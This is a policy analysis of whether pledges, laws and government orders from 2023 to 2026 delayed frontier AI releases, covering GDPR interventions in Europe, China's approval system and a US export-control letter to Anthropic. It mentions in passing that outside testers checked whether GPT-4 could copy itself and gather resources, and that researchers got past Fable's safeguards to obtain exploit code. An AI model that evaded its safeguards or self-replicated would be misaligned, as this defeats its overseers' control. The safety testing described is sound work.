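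The largest problem is deciding what counts as a new model, because an average gap depends only on the dates of the first and last launches and the number of gaps between them. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 about 186 days apart, with Opus 4.1 in between. If Opus 4.1 counts as a flagship, the average gap is 93 days, and Anthropic sped up from its earlier average of 160. If Opus 4.1 is only an update, there is one gap of 186 days, and Anthropic slowed down. If both Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, count, the average falls to 62 days.

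Counting only whole-number versions reverses the trend at Anthropic. Claude 2 came 119 days after Claude, Claude 3 came 237 days after Claude 2, and Claude 4 came 444 days after Claude 3. OpenAI took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Someone could cite these figures to argue that regulation slowed AI, or the first table to argue the opposite. Both arguments are weak because the companies choose the version numbers, partly for marketing reasons.

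### Delays that companies chose

Cases in which a delay or restriction is already known are more useful, because one can ask who decided on it and why.

| Case | What changed | Who decided | Government measure cited as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Six months of safety work and other improvements before launch | OpenAI | None, and none of the measures existed |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI postponed the release, which came on 5 August | OpenAI | None known |
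| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Only selected companies got access | Anthropic, though the White House later opposed wider access | None known for the original decision |
| Anthropic's next frontier model, November 2026 | Pretraining starts at least six weeks later | Anthropic | None |
| Other new frontier models from Anthropic, 2026 | General release paused | Anthropic | None known |

**GPT-4.** OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 experts took part, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model and was still testing the launch version on 10 March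 2023, four days before releasing it.

OpenAI spent the six months partly on safety and partly on making GPT-4 more accurate and easier to steer, which it would have wanted for commercial reasons anyway. It said it waited partly because it feared a race in which companies lower their safety standards. It hired forecasters to predict how the launch date would affect such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months would make the race accelerate less, but OpenAI launched in March.

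OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before it had promised any government that it would test its models. The promise it made at the White House in July 2023 may have kept it from cutting back on testing for later models, but the later tests alone don't show this.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models, and it had reason to be careful with them, since it could not withdraw the weights once they were published. The *Model Release Notes* entry for 5 August 2025 doesn't mention the postponement or any government measure. The delay can hardly have been an attempt to reduce OpenAI's legal duties in Europe, since the models came out three days after those duties began.

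In April 2026, Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos rather than simply postponing its launch. Restricting access has since become part of how the company sells its models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that on 9 November 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, only for organisations that had passed its verification programmes. Counting this as a delay of the whole model would be misleading, because people outside those programmes are still waiting for Mythos but can use Fable.

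The EU duties and California's SB 53 were both in force when Anthropic first restricted Mythos. Neither required Anthropic to limit the model to selected companies, though both could have given it some reason to be careful. Anthropic's stated reason was that hackers might exploit the model, which it could have concluded without either law.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of six weeks. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this doesn't affect models already on sale. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and that pause had no fixed length. Johnson's article incorrectly describes the six-week training delay as a delay to a release.

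Losing six weeks of training time could delay the launch by more or less than six weeks. Anthropic could make up some of the time in post-training or testing, or the model could need longer than expected. The company has said it will postpone the training further if necessary. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, which could slow development further.

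Amodei said the company had acted proactively and not because of an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would not have shown up in the comparison of launch gaps, which could detect only a change of about 11 weeks or more in the average gap.

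Pressure from outside the company may have played a part, but the best-documented pressure came from people in the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. Some in the industry credited the letter for training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer. Amodei signed the letter, so pressure on Anthropic's management is hard to separate from management's own views.

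Anthropic may also have been anticipating new laws. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and their leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A company that expects strict rules has a motive to show that it can restrain itself, and perhaps to shape those rules around what it already does. If that was part of the reason, the delay would be an effect of possible future regulation, not of the pledges, the executive order or the laws that governments had adopted by 2025.

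## Launches that came late in Europe, and which law delayed them

When a company releases the same model in two markets, the earlier date is a fair guide to when the model was ready for the later one. Launch dates from a single market offer no such comparison. Suppose a company releases a model in the United States on 4 March and in the European Union ten weeks later. The model was finished by 4 March, and the pressure from rivals was much the same in both places, but the law was different, and perhaps so were the languages and the computing power available to serve each region.

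Britain is a useful third case because its users speak English and its data protection law closely resembles the EU's, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. If a model comes late to both Britain and the EU, the Act is unlikely to be the main cause.

The White House, Bletchley and Seoul pledges applied wherever a company launched a model, so comparing launch dates in Europe with those elsewhere mainly tests the effect of the AI Act.

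### GovAI's count of late releases

GovAI's data covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years. About 41 of them (11%) came to the EU later than to the United States or never came, and the same was true of about 26 (7%) in Britain. These counts add up to roughly the 68 cases whose causes GovAI examined, so it apparently counted a model twice if it was late or missing in both places.

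The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. In nine, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three cases are in neither group.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for models trained on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than text-only models.

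The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's personal data, and to tell them what they do with it. Developers of language models have trouble meeting these rules because they train the models on huge amounts of text that mentions real people, most of whom don't know their data is being used. The GDPR is older than all seven measures from 2023 to 2025, so a delay it caused is not an effect of them.

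Meta had the highest rate of late and withheld releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. It wanted to train its models on posts from its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram, which gave data regulators an unusually direct reason to intervene. It has also been among the most vocal critics of European AI rules, so it had more reason than most companies to withhold a product in protest.

British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. EU users did have to wait for Claude 3 Opus, which launched in the United States on 4 March 2024 and reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days later, on about 14 May. But the API opened in both places at the same time, so EU companies could build products on Opus from the first day.

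A rule about the model itself would presumably have delayed both, so the obstacle probably had to do with offering an app to consumers, such as the handling of their personal data. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not take effect for another 17 months.

GovAI found that delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, every publicly released model launched in both the EU and Britain without delay, although companies offered some models, including Mythos, only to selected organisations. If the AI Act's duties had been delaying launches, late releases would probably have become more common after those duties began in August 2025. GovAI suggests that delays became rarer because companies had built up their compliance teams, had more commercial reason to launch widely, and knew better what data regulators wanted.

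GovAI calls its study's attributions tentative and says that regulation was not necessarily the only cause in the 56 cases. Its technical reports receive extensive feedback but no formal peer review. The GDPR applied throughout the period, so the study has no pre-GDPR launches for comparison. Only ten of the 96 months fall after the AI Act's duties began, and none fall after the European Commission could enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

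### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

A ChatGPT data breach on 20 March 2023 affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. On 30 March, 16 days after GPT-4's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

In its announcement, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, the Garante cited the breach and also objected that OpenAI gave people no information about its use of their data and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It added that ChatGPT sometimes got facts about people wrong. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply, or it might face a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023).

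The Italian order restricted the use of data rather than the model itself, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI therefore blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he believed OpenAI complied with all privacy laws (The Decoder, 2023).

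The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April to get the order lifted:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and show it to Italian users before they signed up
- ask users to declare that they were adults
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
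- let people object to the use of their data for training
- let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after being unavailable for about four weeks. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it had "addressed or clarified" the issues. None of the conditions concerned how capable or dangerous the model was.

The Garante also made demands that fell due after the service could return, including a publicity campaign by 15 May about the use of personal data for training. It later accused OpenAI of never running the campaign. If that is true, OpenAI took a few weeks to meet the conditions for restoring the service in Italy but ignored a demand that didn't affect its return.

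This accusation was part of a November 2024 decision that also fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's regulator had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, so the Garante should have handed over the case. The annulled decision was separate from the March 2023 order that took ChatGPT offline.

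### Bard in Ireland and Britain

In the first half of 2023, Google released its chatbot Bard in around 180 countries, including the United States and Britain but none in the EU, according to Silicon Republic's *Google AI chatbot Bard finally arrives in the EU* (2023). In May, Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads the supervision of Google for the EU, that it intended to launch Bard in the EU in June.

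In the week of the planned launch, the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said the regulator had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, Silicon Republic reported. In such an assessment, a company works out the risks to people whose data it uses. Doyle told The Irish Times (2023) that the DPC sent Google a detailed set of questions and Google paused the launch.

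Bard reached the EU on 13 July with clearer information for users and more control over their data. This included a way to opt out of data collection, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fortune (2023). Google also agreed to send the DPC a report after three months. In its announcement, Google wrote that it had "proactively engaged" with privacy regulators, but the DPC had seen no supporting documents by the week the launch was originally due.

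The pause lasted about a month. Europeans waited much longer than Americans in total, but Google had planned to launch in the EU only in June, so the DPC's questions can't explain the wait before then. Google may have chosen June because it expected trouble under the GDPR, or for other reasons.

On 15 June, two days after news of the Irish objections broke, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), also asked Google for any impact assessments of Bard or PaLM 2, the model behind it. By then, people in Britain were already using Bard. The Irish regulator had asked for the same document under a very similar law, but before Bard's EU launch, and only the EU's users had to wait. This fits GovAI's view that the EU had more late releases than Britain because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify it.

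In September 2024, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Google's use of personal data in developing PaLM 2, as DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU* reports. Bard had launched in the EU with that model 14 months earlier.

### Meta's assistant and its image models

In 2024, Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked Meta to delay the training, acting also on behalf of other European data regulators. Meta agreed, and also postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. According to Tech Monitor, Meta said the regulators' demands would leave people with "a second-rate experience" and called the request "a step backwards for European innovation".

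Meta AI had been available in the United States since 2023. It reached the EU in March 2025 as a text-only chatbot that Meta had not trained on data from EU users, according to The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance*. Meta did not resume its plan to train on European posts until May 2025. By then it had added clearer notices, easier ways to object, and technical safeguards such as removing identifying details from the data, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

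Meta launched the assistant two months before it began using the data without which the assistant was supposed to be second-rate. The DPC had asked Meta to delay only the training. At least some of the nine-month wait therefore looks like Meta's own decision.

In Meta's defence, the law was unclear in June 2024. That December, at the DPC's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators, published its first opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models. Meta launched three months later. Before the opinion, a company might reasonably have feared that a regulator would make it withdraw a new assistant soon after launch.

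In July 2024, Meta also decided not to release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. The Day After AI attributes this to the same Irish intervention. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, and a representative told Axios that British regulators had been clearer about what the law required. If that was the real reason, how regulators explained and enforced the law mattered more than its wording.

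### How far data protection law was binding

The GDPR was legally binding in all these cases, since regulators could fine companies for breaking it. But only Italy's regulator issued an order that made the service unavailable.

| Case | What the regulator did | Did the law require the delay? | Did the law change the date or terms in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | Yes, in effect | Yes, about four weeks offline and new terms for users |
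| Bard in the EU, 2023 | Asked detailed questions | No order to wait, though the duties applied | Yes, about a month's delay and new user controls |
| Meta AI in the EU, 2024–2025 | Asked Meta to delay training on European posts | No, the request concerned training | Partly, but Meta could probably have launched sooner |
| Multimodal Llama in the EU, from 2024 | No known action against these models | No known order | Probably, if Meta's explanation is accurate |

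A company may treat a regulator's question or request much like an order if it thinks an order could follow. In August 2024, the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent ruling to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead regulator had used such powers over AI before. The case limited xAI's training data, but there is no sign that it delayed Grok-2, which also came out in August.

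Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has lasted much longer than its ban on ChatGPT and was still in place in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes this to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. GovAI's figures exclude this case because the study covered only four American companies.

Fines had much less visible effect than these interventions. The Court of Rome annulled the fine from the only final decision by any European data regulator about the period when ChatGPT launched. The power to interrupt a service mattered more, partly because regulators could use it quickly. The European Commission could not restrict a model until a year after the AI Act's duties began. This difference may largely explain why the GDPR delayed launches and the AI Act apparently didn't, though the GDPR had also already applied for about five years when regulators turned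 to ChatGPT.

### Whether companies blame the law for their own choices

GovAI relied on public sources, and the most detailed public explanation of a delay often comes from the company. Companies have good reasons to exaggerate the role of regulation. Blaming a regulator is less embarrassing than admitting to a chip shortage or an unfinished product, and a company can use a late launch to argue against a law it dislikes.

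Meta made this argument in February 2025, when its public policy director, Chris Yiu, told an audience in Stockholm that strict regulation had slowed the arrival of its AI glasses in Europe, according to Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Earlier that month, Meta's Joel Kaplan had criticized the EU's Code of Practice for imposing "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements". The Code was still a draft, so it can't have delayed the glasses.

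*EU Loosens AI Regulations* reports that Meta promptly adjusted when the EU began to relax its AI rules in 2025. This doesn't show whether the rules had really been holding Meta back or Meta had been delaying launches to press for looser rules, because a company would react the same way in either case.

A company's claim that regulation delayed a launch is more credible where a regulator confirms what happened. The Garante published its order against ChatGPT and its conditions for lifting it, and the DPC described its questions about Bard and how Google responded. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT before it returned to Italy, and Google changed Bard before it reached the EU. OpenAI had little to gain from losing its Italian users for a month. Meta's explanations deserve more doubt because its 2025 launch undercut what it had said in 2024. If many of GovAI's 56 cases rest only on a company's word,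 regulation probably caused somewhat fewer delays than the study suggests.

The same bias makes GovAI's finding about the AI Act more convincing. Companies that opposed the Act had a motive to blame it for late launches, which should have made evidence against it easier to find. In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) described delays attributed to the AI Act for OpenAI, the GDPR for Meta, and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for Apple. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still nine months away, so they could have delayed OpenAI only if it was preparing for them early. GovAI's data include OpenAI's releases from that period, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any.

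OpenAI's Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, also arrived late. It came out in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and Britain on 20 January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), which blamed regulation in both places. Since the AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, it can't explain the British delay unless OpenAI was treating the two markets as one. Sora is also a specialised video tool, so its delay is weak evidence of how the law affects frontier models.

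### After the AI Act became enforceable

The start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). By early December, no company was known to have cited the AI Act as its reason for launching a frontier model late in Europe or withholding it. But that was only four months after enforcement began, and companies negotiating with the Commission may prefer not to complain in public.

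Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that Europe has no pre-release check. Both can be right, because the Commission could have the power to inspect some models without requiring every model to pass an inspection.

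Such a power could still delay a launch, as happened with Bard. Google did not need the DPC's approval to launch Bard, but the DPC's questions were enough to make it wait. If the Commission's AI Office sent similar questions shortly before a launch, the company would have to decide whether to launch without answering them, and it could now be fined under the AI Act if it had broken its duties.

The EU may soon loosen the data rules that caused most of the known delays. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was considering changes to make these rules more workable for AI development. The EU was also reviewing its copyright rules, and Markeviciute warns that applying those too rigidly could make the most advanced models harder to get in Europe.

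## Permits and stop orders that did hold models back

The pledges, the executive order and the laws from 2023 to 2025 did not require companies to get government permission to launch a model, except in China, where companies needed it from August 2023. In June 2026, the US government also used a 2018 law to require a licence for access to two models.

### China's filing system and Ernie Bot

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued interim measures for generative AI on 10 July 2023, and these took effect on 15 August, according to *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* (Gong, 2023). The measures cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in China. They exempt research and business tools that don't serve the public directly, so a developer can train a model and sell it to corporate clients without having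 to follow the measures.

Article 17 of the measures applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which clearly includes general chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. As written, the filing rule looks like a requirement to notify the regulator, because the older algorithm rules that Article 17 refers to let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts.

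In practice, companies must submit their assessments and get clearance before they release a mass-market AI product in China, as TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* reports. A company applies to the provincial office of the cyberspace administration, which examines the application, tests the model and passes the case to the national regulator.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and the model must give acceptable answers to 90% of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The White House pledges had no such pass mark. But the Chinese tests mostly check what a model will say, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and focus much less on whether it could help someone build a weapon.

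Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, went through the process before that standard existed. Baidu released it in March 2023 behind a waiting list, which grew to about 1.2 million people, according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023). Baidu became the first company to receive approval on 30 August and opened Ernie Bot to everyone the next day. Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023) reports that the approval followed regulatory setbacks.

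*Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) reports that ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu, MiniMax and two research institutes released their models on the same day. So many organisations are unlikely to have finished their models on the same day by chance, so most must have been waiting for permission.

The length of Baidu's delay is harder to establish. If Ernie Bot was otherwise ready for the public when the measures took effect on 15 August, its release on 31 August was delayed by 16 days. If it was ready in March, the delay was more than five months, mostly before the measures were in force. Baidu would then have been waiting because of pressure from regulators or because it expected the rules. It may also have needed some of those months to improve the chatbot or find enough chips to serve everyone.

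### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling internet platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The advisory didn't explain how to apply, how long officials would take or what counted as unreliable. Since every language model makes mistakes, the rule could have covered all of them. After startups protested, the minister responsible said the rule was meant for large platforms. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for labels warning of possible errors and no longer mentioned permission.

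Read literally, India's first advisory required companies to get government permission before releasing a model. It warned of penalties under the country's existing IT law, but that law had no permit system for AI models, so the ministry might have struggled to punish a company that ignored the advisory. Anthropic launched Claude 3 on 4 March, three days after the advisory came out, and no company is known to have held a model back because of it. Outsiders could easily have missed such a delay, though, since it need only have lasted two weeks.

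### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn.

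The letter left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone. An order about personal data had similarly taken ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023.

On 26 June, a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable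 5 became available again the next day.

The letter came three days after Fable's public launch, so it didn't delay the original release and was closer to a recall. Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved its release. If that is right, passing the review gave the company very little protection.

Fable also came back on different terms. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocked the technique that had worried officials. It blocked more harmless requests in ordinary programming too, which Anthropic would presumably have avoided if it could. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. Those promises could affect more launches than the order did.

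### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

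Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call."

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed nothing special. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted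 it to come from a statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and most of the technical evidence comes from its own tests. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government's best argument is probably that nobody could be sure within three days that the weakness was narrow. Anthropic itself had also called the underlying model too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who made a similar point about the company's publicity.

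Some observers suspected a different motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). The quick reversal fits Sacks's account, though it would also fit an attempt to make the company more cooperative.

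### Doubts about the legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

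The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Canada sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on a computer elsewhere. BIS had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

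The restriction on foreigners inside the United States raises a similar problem. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. The essay finds this argument weak because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on their computers, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export.

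The military intelligence regulation also fits the letter poorly, because it concerns particular countries such as China and Russia, while the letter applied equally to a British hospital.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule. The order was still binding in practice, because Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by ignoring it to test whether it was lawful, and even a successful lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the negotiations did.

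### GPT-5.6: a request without an order

OpenAI received no such letter about GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved customers. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. Sam Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He gave no details, so the changes may have been to the safeguards, the launch plan or something minor. He had told staff beforehand that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later",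 and it came after 13 days, so OpenAI seems to have known roughly how long the request would delay the release.

OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, an official says that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

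This seems legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI had a legal right to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but chose not to. Altman had told his staff that the government was approving customers one at a time, and Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

Asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler testified that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that expects BIS to restrict its models if it refuses a request has a strong reason to treat the request as binding.

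### The voluntary review order of June 2026

The White House official based the denial on the order President Trump signed on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It would let developers ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners who would get the model first. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability.

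The review lasts up to 30 days and ends when the company releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If partners get the model two weeks before the public, a full review has to start 44 days before the public launch. Some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day review instead of the 90 days in the earlier draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

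The finished framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to people briefed on it (Axios, *Scoop*, 4 August 2026). The White House showed it to selected companies but decided not to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company followed the framework or whether doing so delayed a launch.

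The White House official also said that the order bars any mandatory licensing of new models, but its text states only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. This leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws to impose a licensing requirement on Anthropic.

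### The five questions for each case

| Question | Ernie Bot, 2023 | India's first advisory, 2024 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | GPT-5.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the measure cover the model? | Yes | Potentially any model on a large platform | Yes, by name | Yes, officials asked about this model |
| Was it in force at launch? | Not in March, but yes when the service opened to the public | Only for launches from 1 to 15 March | No, it came three days later | The request came before the preview |
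| Did it require something before release? | Yes, an assessment and clearance | Yes, permission | Yes, a licence for access by foreign nationals | Not in law |
| Could anyone outside the company stop the release or punish a breach? | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, though a court might have disagreed | Not under the request, though the government could threaten export controls |
| Is there evidence that the date or terms changed? | Yes, it opened the day after approval | None | Yes, 18 days under controls and a stricter filter | Yes, about 20 customers at first and everyone 13 days later |

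Legal force was a poor guide to practical effect in two of these cases. India's advisory told companies to seek permission but apparently changed nothing. OpenAI changed its launch after a White House request that had no legal force. The difference probably depended largely on what companies expected to happen if they refused. The Indian ministry dropped its demand within two weeks, whereas OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight.

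### Where the American power came from

The power the US government used against Anthropic came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not from any pledge or law from 2023 to 2025. Biden's executive order had relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act. Axios noted in July 2026 that Trump had not invoked that Act against AI companies.

The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency. The rule mainly restricted exports of AI chips, but it also placed new export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

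Even if the rule had survived, it would not have covered what Anthropic was doing in June 2026, because it controlled the export of weights and Anthropic's customers never received any. It might have delayed a company that wanted to run a new model in a foreign data centre, since that can mean sending the weights abroad. Scrapping the rule left the Commerce Department without an established category for AI models, which may be one reason it relied on a private letter with such an uncertain legal basis. The restriction the department imposed was in some ways much broader than the old rule, which it had said thirteen months earlier "would have stifled American innovation".

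The earlier voluntary measures did supply people who could test models. CAISI is the renamed US AI Safety Institute, which had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI's researchers also tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

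The centre had an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year. The law didn't require a test, so Lutnick could have sent his letter without any testers. But without them he would have found it harder to judge when it was safe to withdraw the controls, so the voluntary agreements of 2024 may have helped to shorten the shutdown.
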